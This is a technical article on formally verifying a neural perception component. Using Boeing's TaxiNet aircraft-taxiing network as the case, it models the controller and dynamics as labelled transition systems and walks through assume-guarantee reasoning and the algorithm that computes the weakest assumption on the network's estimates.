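# Formal verification of neural network behaviour using automaton models of the environment

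## What problem does the method solve, and how is the environment modelled?

Formal verification means proving, by logic or by exhaustive search, that a system meets a written specification. Engineers use it on circuits, protocols and safety-critical software. Any such proof requires a description of the system, a description of its environment, and the specification. Seshia, Desai and colleagues observed in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* that the specification is a problem for neural networks. Interest in verifying them was growing, but researchers had written surprisingly little about what to verify.

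A deep neural network is a function with thousands to billions of numerical parameters, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Engineers do not write down the rule it computes, and usually do not write down the rule it should compute either. This matters when a network estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images and the aircraft steers by that estimate. Some errors will steer the aircraft off the taxiway, while others are harmless.

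One line of research derives a neural network's missing specification from the system's other components. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) develops this approach on TaxiNet, the network in an experimental taxiing system from Boeing. The method models the steering controller and the aircraft's motion as finite automata, allows the network to output any value, and computes which outputs keep the aircraft on the taxiway, without examining the network's internals. The "environment" in this model is the controller and the aircraft, which react to the network's outputs. The model leaves out fog, sun glare and skid marks, which most people would call the environment.

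### What network verifiers check

Tools that verify neural networks take a condition on the input and a condition on the output and try to prove that the first implies the second. With $x$ for the input and $y$ for the network's output, they check

$$\forall x, y.\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, y).$$

The scheme is general, but it is hard to find a $P$ and a $Q$ worth proving when $x$ is a photograph. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of a classifier of animal pictures, which is correct if it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats. Applying formal methods to it would require a mathematical definition of when a picture shows a dog, and such a definition would probably make the network unnecessary.

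So verifiers mostly settle for a weaker property that does have a definition, namely that small changes to an image should not change the answer. Seshia and colleagues write it as follows. Fix an image $x$. Let $\delta$ be a change to it, $\mu(\delta)$ the size of the change, $\beta$ a bound on that size, $\Delta$ the set of changes under consideration, and $T(x)$ the set of answers that an attacker would like to provoke. The network $f$ is locally robust at $x$ if, for every $\delta$,

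$$[\mu(\delta) < \beta \;\wedge\; \delta \in \Delta] \;\Rightarrow\; f(x + \delta) \notin T(x).$$

Typically $T(x)$ contains every answer except the correct one, so the formula treats all wrong answers alike. For the taxiway, it counts a wrong report as a failure even if the error does not change the steering, and it does not describe what happens to the aircraft over the next few seconds. A proof of robustness also covers only the neighbourhoods of the images chosen for checking.

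Seshia and colleagues similarly argue that not all misclassifications are equally important, and that the field needs a way to get from specifications of the whole system to specifications of the component. System specifications are easy to write, at least for engineered systems. For example, "the aircraft stays within eight metres of the centre line" is short and precise, and nobody has to define what a taxiway looks like. Earlier work by Seshia and colleagues had derived constraints on a network's inputs from such statements, but those constraints only guided a search for failures and did not amount to a specification of the network.

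Size is the other obstacle. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, each with 256 levels, so there are $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible images. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) write in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that network verification still generally scales only to networks of modest size, and that realistic sensors are hard to model, especially when light and weather disturb them.

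An early attempt at the bridge started from the network's end. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, a white paper, proposed to write contracts for networks in four steps. An algorithm first groups training inputs that lie close together and share the same true label. Each group defines a region with a centre $c$ and a radius $r$. A solver then tries to prove that the network gives one and the same label everywhere in the region:

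$$|x - c| < r \;\Rightarrow\; \mathit{Label}(x) = \mathit{Label}(c).$$

The network's contract is the set of all statements the solver proves. The white paper reports results for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's networks take five numbers as input rather than an image. The method proved 177 regions safe, 125 against every wrong label and 52 only against particular wrong labels.

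The authors then sketched how such contracts would apply to a car that must stop at red lights. Under the first, which covers the brakes and the vehicle, the speed falls to zero within three seconds if the label that arrives is "red". Under the second, which covers the network, an image of a red light inside the proved regions gets the label "red". Together they imply that the car stops for images inside those regions. The proof doesn't cover images outside them, so the authors suggested guards that would detect such images during operation and trigger a fail-safe action.

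The white paper also says that mistaking a green light for a yellow one may be tolerable, while mistaking green for red is something the designer may want to rule out. This is sensible, but it comes from the authors' knowledge of traffic, and the method doesn't derive it from an analysis of the car. In 2023, Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledged that the white paper had left open how to relate a network's contracts precisely to the safety of the system. They analysed the vehicle to find out what it requires of the network, rather than analysing the network to find out what its behaviour implies for the vehicle.

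### The control loop and its two parts

These systems have four components that act in a cycle. A sensor, here a camera, takes an image. The perception network estimates the system's state from the image, and the controller uses the estimate to choose a command. The physical system responds by moving to a new state, which the camera captures in the next image. Adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance in cars have roughly the same structure.

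The *actual* is the true state of the physical system at a given step, as represented in the model. The *estimate* is the state that the network outputs at that step. For the aircraft, each consists of a position and a heading.

The first two components are hard to model, partly because the network is large and partly because a single position on the taxiway can produce many different images. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), a companion study of the same aircraft, therefore treats the camera as a map from each state to a probability distribution over images. Light and weather vary, and sensors fail briefly. These changes can greatly affect the network, so an accurate model of perception would have to include the weather. Watson and colleagues found that TaxiNet picked the correct heading interval for 91.25% of a set of bright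 images and 53.87% of a set of dark ones.

Engineers already know how to model the controller and the movement of the aircraft, so Păsăreanu and colleagues split the loop into two parts. The *modelled part*, $M_1$, consists of the controller and the physical dynamics. The *perception part*, $M_2$, consists of the sensor and the network. Whether this split is useful depends on what passes between the two parts, which a list of the events in which each component takes part shows.

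| Component | Events | Part |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | actuals, outside conditions, images | $M_2$ |
| Perception network | images, estimates | $M_2$ |
| Controller | estimates, commands | $M_1$ |
| Dynamics | commands, actuals | $M_1$ |

Images occur only inside $M_2$, and commands only inside $M_1$. The two parts share only the actuals, which the dynamics produce and the sensor reads, and the estimates, which the network produces and the controller reads. These two sets of events form the *interface alphabet*, $\Sigma_I = \mathit{Act} \cup \mathit{Est}$. In the smallest TaxiNet model, it has eighteen members, nine actuals and nine estimates. The alphabet does not depend on the number of pixels in the image or parameters in the network, so a larger network with the same set of outputs does not make $M_1$ harder to analyse.

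### Labelled transition systems

The automata that represent $M_1$ are *labelled transition systems*, which are finite sets of states connected by arrows, each labelled with an event. Formally, such a system is a tuple $M = (Q, \Sigma, \delta, q_0)$, where $Q$ is the finite set of states, $\Sigma$ (the alphabet) is the set of observable events, $\delta \subseteq Q \times (\Sigma \cup \{\tau\}) \times Q$ is the transition relation, which lists the arrows, and $q_0$ is the initial state. The symbol $\tau$ stands for an internal step that no other component can observe.

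The TaxiNet controller is a small example, with eleven states counted from the code. A single arrow leaves the initial state, labelled `turn` to signal that a new step begins. Nine arrows leave the next state, one for each estimate that the network might report. Each leads to its own state, which has one outgoing arrow that carries a command and returns the controller to the start.

A *trace* is a sequence of observable events that the system can perform from its initial state. Written in the notation of the published code, where `est` marks an estimate and `cmd` a command, one trace of the controller is

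`turn, est[2][0], cmd[1], turn, est[1][1], cmd[2]`

(the numbers receive their meaning below). The set of all traces of $M$ is its language, $L(M)$.

*Parallel composition*, written $M_1 \parallel M_2$, joins two transition systems into one. Each state of the composition is a pair of states, one from each component. An event in both alphabets can happen only when both components can perform it, and then both move together. If an event is in only one component's alphabet, only that component moves, so events private to different components can interleave in any order.

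In TaxiNet, the controller and the dynamics share the events `turn` and `cmd`. Only the controller performs `est`, and only the dynamics perform `act`, which records a new actual. Each step of the composition begins with a shared `turn`. The dynamics can then accept only a command, which the controller can issue only after receiving an estimate, so the order is `turn`, `est`, `cmd`, `act`. Without `turn`, the next `est` could occur before `act`, because neither event is shared, and the controller could receive an estimate of a state that the aircraft had not yet reached. The `turn` event prevents this by forcing actuals and estimates to alternate. The smallest version of the composition has 99 states and 155 transitions.

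*Hiding* is the operation that restricts attention to chosen events. The notation $M{\downarrow}_\Sigma$ stands for the system $M$ with every event outside $\Sigma$ replaced by the internal step $\tau$. Take this stretch of behaviour of $M_1$:

`turn, est[1][0], cmd[0], act[1][0], turn, est[0][0], cmd[2], act[2][2]`

Hiding everything outside the interface alphabet leaves `est[1][0], act[1][0], est[0][0], act[2][2]`, which are the only events that involve the perception part. Hiding the actuals as well leaves only the two estimates. A program that monitors the network during a real taxi run normally has only the estimates, since an aircraft with direct access to its true position would not need the network.

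A *safety property* states that something bad never happens, and one finite trace is enough to refute it. Such a property can be represented as a transition system $P$ whose language is the set of permitted behaviours. A system $M$ satisfies $P$, written $M \models P$, if every trace of $M$ is in the language of $P$ after hiding the events outside $P$'s alphabet $\alpha(P)$, that is, if $L(M{\downarrow}_{\alpha(P)}) \subseteq L(P)$. To check this, a tool adds an *error state* to $P$, with a transition to it for every forbidden event. It then composes the result with $M$ and searches for a path to the error state. The property holds if there is no such path.

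*Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a set of lecture slides by Pasareanu, illustrates the check with a toy system of two components. The first, Input, performs the events `in` and `send` and then waits for `ack`. The second, Output, waits for `send`, then performs `out` and `ack`. The property requires `in` and `out` to alternate. The two components together satisfy it, but Input alone does not, because an `ack` can arrive before any `out` has occurred, and a second `in` then leads to the error state. Input is not defective, since it satisfies the property in a suitable context. The useful question is which contexts are suitable. In the method, $M_1$ plays the role of Input and the network plays the role of Output.

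As a shortcut, the TaxiNet model includes the two safety properties as error states in the dynamics instead of as separate automata. A forbidden movement of the aircraft leads immediately to an error state. LTSA, a standard analyser for labelled transition systems, can automatically search for a path to such states.

### TaxiNet and its automaton

TaxiNet takes a 360-by-200-pixel colour photograph of the taxiway and returns two numbers. The *cross-track error* is the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and the *heading error* is the angle between the aircraft and the centre line in degrees. TaxiNet is a regression network because its outputs are continuous. Its 24 layers include five convolution layers, which pick out local patterns in the image, and three dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 units just before the output. In the companion study by Păsăreanu and colleagues, its mean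 absolute error on 11,108 test images from Boeing was 1.185 metres for position and 7.86 degrees for heading. In a draft of the assumption paper in NASA's archive, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues write that the network was trained and tested in the X-Plane flight simulator, and that skid marks, poor light and bad weather can make a centre line hard to see.

Boeing supplied two safety properties, which are needed because averages such as these do not show whether the aircraft is safe. Their limits reflect the dimensions of the taxiway. The aircraft must never leave the taxiway, so its cross-track error must stay within 8 metres to either side. Its heading error must never exceed 35 degrees to either side, because an aircraft at a steeper angle would be difficult to manoeuvre back.

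A finite automaton cannot hold continuous values, so the modellers divide position and heading into intervals. The coarsest model uses three of each.

| Code | Position | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | left of centre (−8 m to −2.7 m) | straight (−11.67° to 11.66°) |
| 1 | centre (−2.7 m to 2.7 m) | pointing left (−35° to −11.67°) |
| 2 | right of centre (2.7 m to 8 m) | pointing right (11.66° to 35°) |

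The codes are easy to confuse because the middle interval is 1 for position but 0 for heading. A state is a pair with the position first, so `[1][0]` means "on the centre line, pointing straight" and `[2][1]` means "right of centre, pointing left". The same nine pairs represent both actual and estimated states. The model has no estimate for "off the taxiway" because the network's outputs always fall within the safe range. The aircraft can still leave the taxiway while the network's estimate places it on the centre line.

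The controller has three commands: go straight (`cmd[0]`), turn left (`cmd[1]`) and turn right (`cmd[2]`). Its code uses a chain of tests to sort the nine estimates into three groups of three.

| Command | Estimates that trigger it |
|---|---|
| Go straight | `[0][2]` left of centre, pointing right; `[1][0]` centre, straight; `[2][1]` right of centre, pointing left |
| Turn left | `[1][2]` centre, pointing right; `[2][0]` right of centre, straight; `[2][2]` right of centre, pointing right |
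| Turn right | `[0][0]` left of centre, straight; `[0][1]` left of centre, pointing left; `[1][1]` centre, pointing left |

If the estimate places the aircraft to one side of the centre line, the controller turns it back towards the line, or steers it straight if the estimate shows it already heading that way. If the estimate places the aircraft on the centre line, the controller corrects its heading. Estimates in the same row of the table have the same effect on the aircraft, however different the situations they describe.

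The published code almost certainly contains a misprint. Its first test sends the aircraft straight on when the estimate is `[0][0]`, "left of centre, straight". As written, the code has no branch for `[1][0]`, so the controller would issue no command when the network estimates that the aircraft is centred and heading straight. The text and computed results of Păsăreanu and colleagues both have the aircraft go straight on for `[1][0]`, and the results have it turn right for `[0][0]`. The error probably comes from the companion study, where the same line is correct because the code uses 0 for the centre position.

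The dynamics start in `[1][0]`, on the centre line and pointing straight. At each step they take a command and produce either a new actual or an error. The rules are few:

- An aircraft that points straight and receives the command "straight" stays in its position interval.
- A turn from a straight heading moves the aircraft one interval to that side and leaves it pointing that way.
- An aircraft that already points to one side and receives the command "straight" drifts one more interval to that side, with its heading unchanged.
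- A turn against the current heading straightens the aircraft and does not move it sideways.
- A further turn in the direction in which the aircraft already points takes the heading past 35 degrees, which is an error.
- Any sideways movement out of the outermost interval takes the aircraft off the taxiway, which is the other error.

Applied from the starting state, these rules generate the following table.

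| Actual | Go straight | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[1][0]` centre, straight | `[1][0]` | `[0][1]` | `[2][2]` |
| `[0][1]` left, pointing left | error (position) | error (heading) | `[0][0]` |
| `[0][0]` left, straight | `[0][0]` | error (position) | `[1][2]` |
| `[1][2]` centre, pointing right | `[2][2]` | `[1][0]` | error (heading) |
| `[2][2]` right, pointing right | error (position) | `[2][0]` | error (heading) |
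| `[2][0]` right, straight | `[2][0]` | `[1][1]` | error (position) |
| `[1][1]` centre, pointing left | `[0][1]` | error (heading) | `[1][0]` |

The model includes only seven of the nine conceivable actual states. It leaves out `[0][2]`, where the aircraft is left of centre and pointing right, and its mirror image, `[2][1]`. In this model, an aircraft can come to point right only by moving one interval to the right in the same step, so it cannot end that step in the leftmost interval. The network may still output either one, and the controller has a rule for each, so both remain in the list of estimates.

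Of the 21 combinations of a reachable actual and a command, eight lead to an error, four for each safety property. The first row has no errors. Each row where the aircraft is off to one side and pointing further out has two, so only one command is safe there.

This is a very coarse model of a moving aircraft that leaves out its speed and the duration of each step. Whether the model is faithful to the real aircraft cannot be determined from the automaton itself. There are also finer versions, with more position intervals and the same three headings.

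### Perfect perception and arbitrary estimates

Once they had $M_1$, Păsăreanu and colleagues examined it under two opposite assumptions about the network, which Păsăreanu calls the optimistic and the pessimistic view in her slides.

The optimistic view replaces the camera and the network with an automaton that always outputs the correct estimate, so `est[2][2]` follows `act[2][2]`. Any error must then come from the controller or the dynamics, and engineers can fix it before examining the network. LTSA found no errors in this version of the model.

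That result is weaker than it sounds because the check visits only one of the seven reachable actual states. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight. A perfect network outputs that state, the controller outputs "straight", and the aircraft stays in `[1][0]` for ever. The tables above make a fuller test easy to do by hand. From `[0][1]`, perfect estimates take the aircraft through `[0][0]` and `[1][2]` back to `[1][0]`, and the right-hand side mirrors this. From all nine states, including the two that the model never reaches, the aircraft returns to the centre line, pointing straight, within three steps and without an error. So the controller is sound in the model, but showing this requires the extra starting states. The NASA draft leaves the starting state open as a range, which would let a tool run the same test.

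In the pessimistic view, the controller may receive any of the nine estimates at each step, whatever the actual value, so there is no perception automaton. Păsăreanu and colleagues grant that a well-trained network will usually do much better. They adopt the worst case because even accurate networks degrade under natural disturbances, conditions missing from the training data, and adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Fog or an attacker can affect $M_1$ only by changing which of the nine estimates arrives, and the model already allows all nine at every step. The worst case also covers causes that nobody has thought of, so long as they act through the estimate.

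The companion study replaces the perception part with probabilities measured on the test images. This lets it compute how likely an error is, which the pessimistic, worst-case analysis cannot do, although that analysis needs no images. The study has to assume that the images in operation come from the same fixed distribution as the test images. Its results depend heavily on this assumption, because TaxiNet is much less accurate on dark images than on bright ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe relaxing the assumption as a challenging task for future research.

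Under arbitrary estimates the error states are reachable, as one would expect. This trace is among the shortest that get there:

`start[1][0], turn, est[0][0], cmd[2], act[2][2], turn, est[1][0], cmd[0], err`

The aircraft is on the centre line, but the network estimates that it is to the left. The controller turns right, which leaves the aircraft to the right of centre and pointing further right. The network then estimates "centre, straight", so the controller goes straight on and the aircraft leaves the taxiway after only two wrong estimates. A single wrong estimate never causes this if every other estimate is correct, because no command causes an error from `[1][0]` and correct estimates recover the aircraft from wherever one mistake has put it.

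A network could output `[0][2]`, "left of centre, pointing right", at every step, whatever the camera shows. From the starting state, it would be wrong about both position and heading every time, so it would score zero by the usual measure of accuracy. Yet `[0][2]` triggers the command "straight", so the aircraft would continue safely down the centre line. By contrast, the network in the failing trace might make only two mistakes in an entire taxi run.

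The frequency and size of a network's errors are therefore poor guides to whether it is safe. Safety depends on which estimate arrives in which state and what came before it. The *weakest assumption* is the least restrictive condition on the perception part that still keeps $M_1$ out of its error states. It expresses this dependence, and an algorithm can compute it from the automaton.

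## How is the safe behaviour of the network computed from the automaton?

A model checker can explore every state of $M_1$, but no tool can explore every image a camera might take. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s for programs with interacting parts, avoids this problem by replacing the part that nobody can model with a condition. This condition, the *assumption*, restricts what the missing part may do at the interface. For TaxiNet, it restricts which estimates may follow which actuals.

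### The assume-guarantee rule

The basic statement is a triple, $\langle A, M, P \rangle$, of an assumption, a component and a property. It is true if every system that contains $M$ and satisfies $A$ also satisfies $P$:

$$\forall M'.\; (M \parallel M' \models A) \Rightarrow (M \parallel M' \models P).$$

When all three are labelled transition systems, this amounts to $A \parallel M \models P$. A tool composes the assumption with the component. The composition blocks every event that the assumption forbids, and the tool searches the remaining behaviour for a path to the error state. The triple $\langle \mathit{true}, M, P \rangle$ has no assumption and means that $M$ satisfies $P$ by itself.

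The simplest rule turns two triples into a proof about the whole system:

$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P\rangle \qquad \langle \mathit{true}, M_2, A\rangle}{\langle \mathit{true}, M_1 \parallel M_2, P\rangle}$$

If $M_1$ is safe under the assumption $A$, and $M_2$ satisfies $A$, then the two together are safe. This rule is still used well outside robotics. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) applies contracts of this form to distributed protocols, including one that runs at the database company MongoDB.

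LTSA can check the claim about $M_1$. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to formally check the claim about $M_2$, for the same reasons that they left $M_2$ out of the model. The assumption therefore serves as a requirement that engineers can test the network against or enforce during operation.

The rule does not supply the assumption, and a bad choice makes it useless. $M_1$ is safe if we assume that every estimate is correct, but no real network satisfies that assumption. An assumption that allows any estimate holds for every network, but it lets $M_1$ reach its error states. Engineers long had to find an assumption between these extremes by hand. In *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003) blame this manual work for the limited practical impact of assume-guarantee reasoning until then.

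### The weakest assumption

There is a best choice, and an algorithm can find it. For a component $M$, a property $P$ and an alphabet $\Sigma \subseteq \Sigma_I$, the weakest assumption $A_w^\Sigma$ is a deterministic transition system over $\Sigma$ such that, for every other component $N$,

$$M{\downarrow}_\Sigma \parallel N \models P \iff N \models A_w^\Sigma.$$

An automaton is deterministic if it has no internal steps and no state has two outgoing arrows with the same label. The equivalence means that the components satisfying the assumption are exactly the ones that keep $M$ safe.

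This second half distinguishes the weakest assumption from other sufficient ones. A network that always outputs `[0][2]` violates the assumption "every estimate is correct", yet the aircraft stays on the taxiway, so violating that assumption does not show that the system violates the property. Pasareanu notes in her slides that if a perception part violates the weakest assumption, the whole system does violate the property.

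The idea comes from NASA's work on software for autonomous spacecraft and rovers. In *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (2002), Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer objected that model checkers tested a component in the most general environment, which could do anything at the interface, and reported a failure if any environment could cause one. Their method instead reports that the property holds in every environment, fails in every environment, or holds in exactly those environments that satisfy a generated assumption. They describe the task as a game that the component wins by reaching the error state. The assumption contains all of the environment's winning strategies.

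They tried it on the control software of K9, an experimental Mars rover. In one case, a model with 524 states produced an assumption with seven states, and the design of the rover's coordinating component satisfied it. The 2023 algorithm for perception networks is a slightly modified version of this construction.

### The algorithm, run on TaxiNet

The algorithm takes an automaton $M$, a property $P$ and an alphabet $\Sigma$, and has five lines:

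$$
\begin{aligned}
M' &:= (M \parallel P_{err}){\downarrow}_\Sigma && \text{compose and hide}\\
M'' &:= \mathrm{Propagate}(M') && \text{move the error backward}\\
A_{err} &:= \mathrm{Determinise}(M'') && \text{remove internal steps and choices}\\
\hat{A}_{err} &:= \mathrm{Complete}(A_{err}) && \text{add a sink}\\
A_w &:= \mathrm{RemoveError}(\hat{A}_{err}) && \text{delete the error state}
\end{aligned}
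$$

Here $P_{err}$ is the property with its error state added. Suppose $\Sigma = \Sigma_I$, which contains both the actuals and the estimates. Once the aircraft has reached `[2][2]`, it is right of centre and pointing right, so only a left turn is safe.

The composition has 14 states for this one actual: one before the event `turn`, one after it, nine for the estimates the controller may have received, and three for the commands it may have issued. The other six reachable actuals also have 14 states each, and a separate starting state makes $7 \times 14 + 1 = 99$, the published size of $M_1$. Each actual has 22 transitions (one `turn`, nine estimates, nine commands and three outcomes), so the total is $7 \times 22 + 1 = 155$, which also matches the published number. The total would be 148 if the controller had no command for the estimate `[1][0]`, as in the misprinted code.

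Composing with $P_{err}$ adds nothing here because TaxiNet's safety properties are already encoded as error states in the dynamics. Hiding then replaces `turn`, the commands and the event `err` with the internal step $\tau$, because they are not part of the interface, and leaves the labels of estimates and actuals unchanged.

Next, the algorithm propagates the error backward. If a state has a hidden step (a $\tau$ arrow) to the error state, nothing outside $M_1$ can prevent that step, so the algorithm merges the state into the error state. After the command "straight" at `[2][2]`, the only possible step is a hidden one into the error state, so the state after the command becomes an error. Each controller state that issues "straight" has a hidden step to that state, so these become errors too. The same happens with "turn right". Six of the nine estimate arrows now lead directly to the error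 state. The algorithm does not propagate the error back over those arrows, because the network could have output a different estimate.

Determinisation removes the remaining $\tau$ steps and any choice between arrows with the same label. It uses the subset construction, a standard procedure in which each state of the new automaton represents the set of all states the old one could be in after the same observable events. The algorithm turns any set that contains the error state into the error state, whereas ordinary automata theory treats a set as accepting if at least one of its states is accepting. It does this because the assumption must forbid every sequence of events that could end in a violation.

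At `[2][2]`, the states before and after `turn` merge into one. The three safe estimates, `[1][2]`, `[2][0]` and `[2][2]`, all cause a left turn, so in the published result they lead to a single state, whose next event is the actual `[2][0]`. The table shows the construction for one unsafe and one safe estimate.

| After this operation | Unsafe estimate `[1][0]` | Safe estimate `[2][0]` |
|---|---|---|
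| Composition | `turn, est[1][0], cmd[0], err`, then error state | `turn, est[2][0], cmd[1], act[2][0]` |
| Hiding | `τ, est[1][0], τ, τ`, then error state | `τ, est[2][0], τ, act[2][0]` |
| Propagation | `τ, est[1][0]`, then error state | `τ, est[2][0], τ, act[2][0]` |
| Determinisation | `est[1][0]`, then error state | `est[2][0], act[2][0]` |
| Completion | no change | no change to this path, but new arrows to the sink |
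| Error removal | no arrow for `est[1][0]` | `est[2][0], act[2][0]` |

For the whole of $M_1$, determinisation leaves 14 states besides the error state. In seven of them, one for each reachable actual, the next step is an estimate, and in the other seven the aircraft moves next. This automaton, $A_{err}$, records every sequence of actuals and estimates that ends in a violation, and is also the starting point for extracting constraints on single states.

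Completion handles events that have no arrow from a given state. For example, in the state that follows a safe estimate at `[2][2]`, the only arrow is `act[2][0]`, because a left turn has no other outcome in the model. The algorithm adds a *sink*, a state that loops back to itself on every event, and sends every missing arrow there. Behaviours that reach the sink never occur in $M_1$, so there is no reason to restrict the network in them.

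The sink can make an assumption weaker than its designers expect. In a test on the rover, Giannakopoulou and colleagues expected the assumption to require other components to take a lock before using a shared variable, but the generated assumption was less strict. A component holding the lock can never read a value that another component has just written, because no other component can change the variable during that time. The algorithm sent any such reading to the sink and placed no condition on what followed. For TaxiNet, the same leniency is justified only if the model of the aircraft's dynamics is accurate. If a real aircraft ended a left turn in a state that the model excludes, the assumption would be in its sink and would permit every later estimate.

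Finally, the algorithm deletes the error state and all arrows into it, which leaves 14 states and the sink. A perception part satisfies the assumption if each of its sequences of actuals and estimates is a path through this automaton. After `act[2][2]`, only the three estimates that cause a left turn have an arrow.

The construction can produce a state in which no estimate is allowed, because propagation stops at estimates even when all of them are unsafe. Only a network that outputs nothing would satisfy the assumption in such a state. Giannakopoulou and colleagues recommend treating these deadlocks as a sign of a fault in the component under analysis. TaxiNet has no such deadlocks, because each of its seven reachable actuals has at least one safe command.

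### Why errors also move back over actuals

In 2002, propagation followed only hidden events, but the 2023 version also follows actuals. If an actual leads to the error state, the preceding state also becomes an error.

In a parallel composition, either component can block a shared event by not taking part in it. This is reasonable for two programs that exchange messages but wrong for an aircraft and a camera, because the dynamics produce the actuals and the perception part only reads them. The network determines its estimates but cannot stop the aircraft from moving. A useful assumption about perception must therefore block the estimates that lead to the error and never block an actual.

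The earlier draft of the paper in NASA's archive has no propagation step. Păsăreanu and colleagues argue in it that only estimates can lead directly to the error state, because $M_1$ can fail only after the controller has read an estimate and issued a command. On TaxiNet the draft's algorithm gives the same 14 states. The violation in that model is a separate event, `err`, outside the interface alphabet, so it becomes a hidden step. Determinisation alone then moves the error back to the estimate, because any set of states that contains the error counts as an error.

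The draft's algorithm goes wrong if the model represents the violation as an `act` event. This would be a natural way to write the model, and Pasareanu's slides on the probabilistic analysis of TaxiNet encode values outside the permitted intervals as −1. If $M_1$ did the same, the command "straight" from `[2][2]` would lead to `act[-1][2]`, an aircraft off the right-hand edge, and that event would lead to the error state. The algorithm would not hide `act[-1][2]`, because that event belongs to the interface alphabet. It would keep the arrow for `est[1][0]` and delete the arrow for `act[-1][2]`.

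The resulting assumption forbids the aircraft's departure from the taxiway but permits the estimate that causes it. In theory, a perception automaton could satisfy this assumption by blocking `act[-1][2]`, so that the composition never reaches the error state. A real perception component cannot prevent a departure this way. It accepts every actual, so it would violate the assumption only after the aircraft had left the taxiway, which is too late for a monitor. A search of the automaton for forbidden estimates would find none at `[2][2]`. With propagation over actuals, the error moves back to `est[1][0]` and the assumption blocks the estimate instead.

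### Why the result is weakest

Giannakopoulou and colleagues prove each half of the equivalence by contradiction. Both proofs use the fact that, by construction, the error traces of $A_{err}$ are exactly the error traces of $M \parallel P_{err}$ with the events outside the assumption's alphabet removed.

Suppose first that a component $N$ satisfies the assumption but the system $M \parallel N$ is unsafe. Then some trace of the system leads to the error state. Removing everything except the interface events from this trace leaves a trace of $N$, because $N$ took part in all of these events. The shortened trace is also an error trace of $A_{err}$, because $M$ reached the error state along it. So $N$ has a trace that the assumption forbids, which contradicts the supposition.

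Now suppose that $M \parallel N$ is safe but $N$ violates the assumption. Then $N$ has a trace whose interface events form an error trace of $A_{err}$. By the same fact, $M$ has a trace with the same interface events that leads to the error state. The two traces agree on every shared event and differ only in private ones, which can interleave freely, so they combine into one trace of the whole system that ends in a violation. This contradicts the safety of $M \parallel N$.

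Propagation over actuals adds a case to this second half. An error trace of $A_{err}$ may now end with an estimate, while $M_1$ reaches the error state only with the actual $a$ that comes next. Păsăreanu and colleagues close the gap with the alternation of actuals and estimates. After an estimate, the perception part has to read an actual, and that actual must be $a$, so the longer trace occurs in the system as well. (Their printed sketch of this half begins by supposing that the system violates the property, an evident misprint for "satisfies".)

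The argument holds only if the perception part accepts every actual the dynamics produce. An automaton that did not accept `act[-1][2]` would keep the composition formally safe but would still violate the assumption. The 2023 theorem covers every perception part $M_2$, but the result is weakest only among those that accept every actual. Every physical camera does, so the restriction has no effect in practice.

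### Estimates without actuals

Păsăreanu and colleagues also run the same algorithm with a smaller alphabet, containing only the estimates, to build a second assumption, $A_w^{Est}$. They do this because an onboard monitor usually has no access to the true position. The algorithm then treats the actual values as hidden steps, like the commands.

Hiding more events can only make an assumption stricter. Păsăreanu and colleagues state in the NASA draft that if one alphabet contains another, the assumption over the larger alphabet permits everything that the assumption over the smaller one permits, and that the assumption over the full interface permits the most.

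This is because of how determinisation treats sets. When the actuals are visible, the automaton has a separate state for each one, and an estimate needs to be safe only in the state where the aircraft is. When they are hidden, several actuals may fit the same history of estimates, so the next estimate must be safe in all of them.

Suppose a gust in the first step could leave the aircraft in either `[0][1]` or `[2][2]`, whatever the command. With actuals in the alphabet, the assumption would require an estimate that causes a right turn in `[0][1]` and one that causes a left turn in `[2][2]`. An accurate network would satisfy both. With estimates alone, the two cases form a single set, and no single estimate causes both turns. The assumption would permit one estimate and then nothing, so no working network could satisfy it. In the extreme case, the language of the assumption is empty, so no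 restriction over the chosen alphabet can make the system safe.

The smaller alphabet loses no information here because the published TaxiNet model has no gusts. The starting state is fixed, each estimate determines the command, and each command determines the next actual, so the sequence of estimates determines where the aircraft is. $A_w^{Est}$ therefore has seven states, one for each reachable actual. Both assumptions permit the same taxi runs. In its initial state, $A_w^{Est}$ has a loop for `[0][2]`, `[1][0]` and `[2][1]`, the three estimates that trigger "straight", so a network that always outputs `[0][2]` never violates the assumption.

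Navigators call this dead reckoning, and it is only as reliable as the known starting point and the model of the aircraft's movement. If the dynamics were uncertain, the two assumptions would no longer be equivalent, and the version without actuals would become stricter.

An alphabet can also lie between the estimates alone and the full interface, for example by adding a compass reading to the estimates. In 2007, NASA researchers and colleagues published a technique to search for a sufficient alphabet automatically. Pasareanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) combine it with a procedure that learns assumptions. The search starts from part of the interface and adds events as needed until the tool either proves the property or finds a violation.

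### Learning an assumption by trial and error

The 2002 algorithm gives no result until it has finished, so the user gets nothing if the model is too large for the computer's memory. Cobleigh and colleagues replaced it with a procedure that guesses an assumption, checks the guess and improves it.

The guesses come from L\*, Angluin's algorithm for learning an unknown automaton by asking two kinds of question. The first is whether a particular sequence of events belongs to the automaton's language. A model checker answers it by running the sequence on $M_1$ and looking for a violation. The second is whether a complete guess $A_i$ is right, which takes up to three checks. The model checker first tests whether $M_1$ is safe under $A_i$. If it isn't, the guess is too weak, and the failing trace goes back to L\*. If it is, the model checker tests whether $M_2$ satisfies $A_i$. If so, the proof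 is complete. Otherwise, the test yields a trace of $M_2$ that $A_i$ forbids, and the model checker runs this trace on $M_1$. The system is unsafe if the trace causes a violation; otherwise, the guess is too strict.

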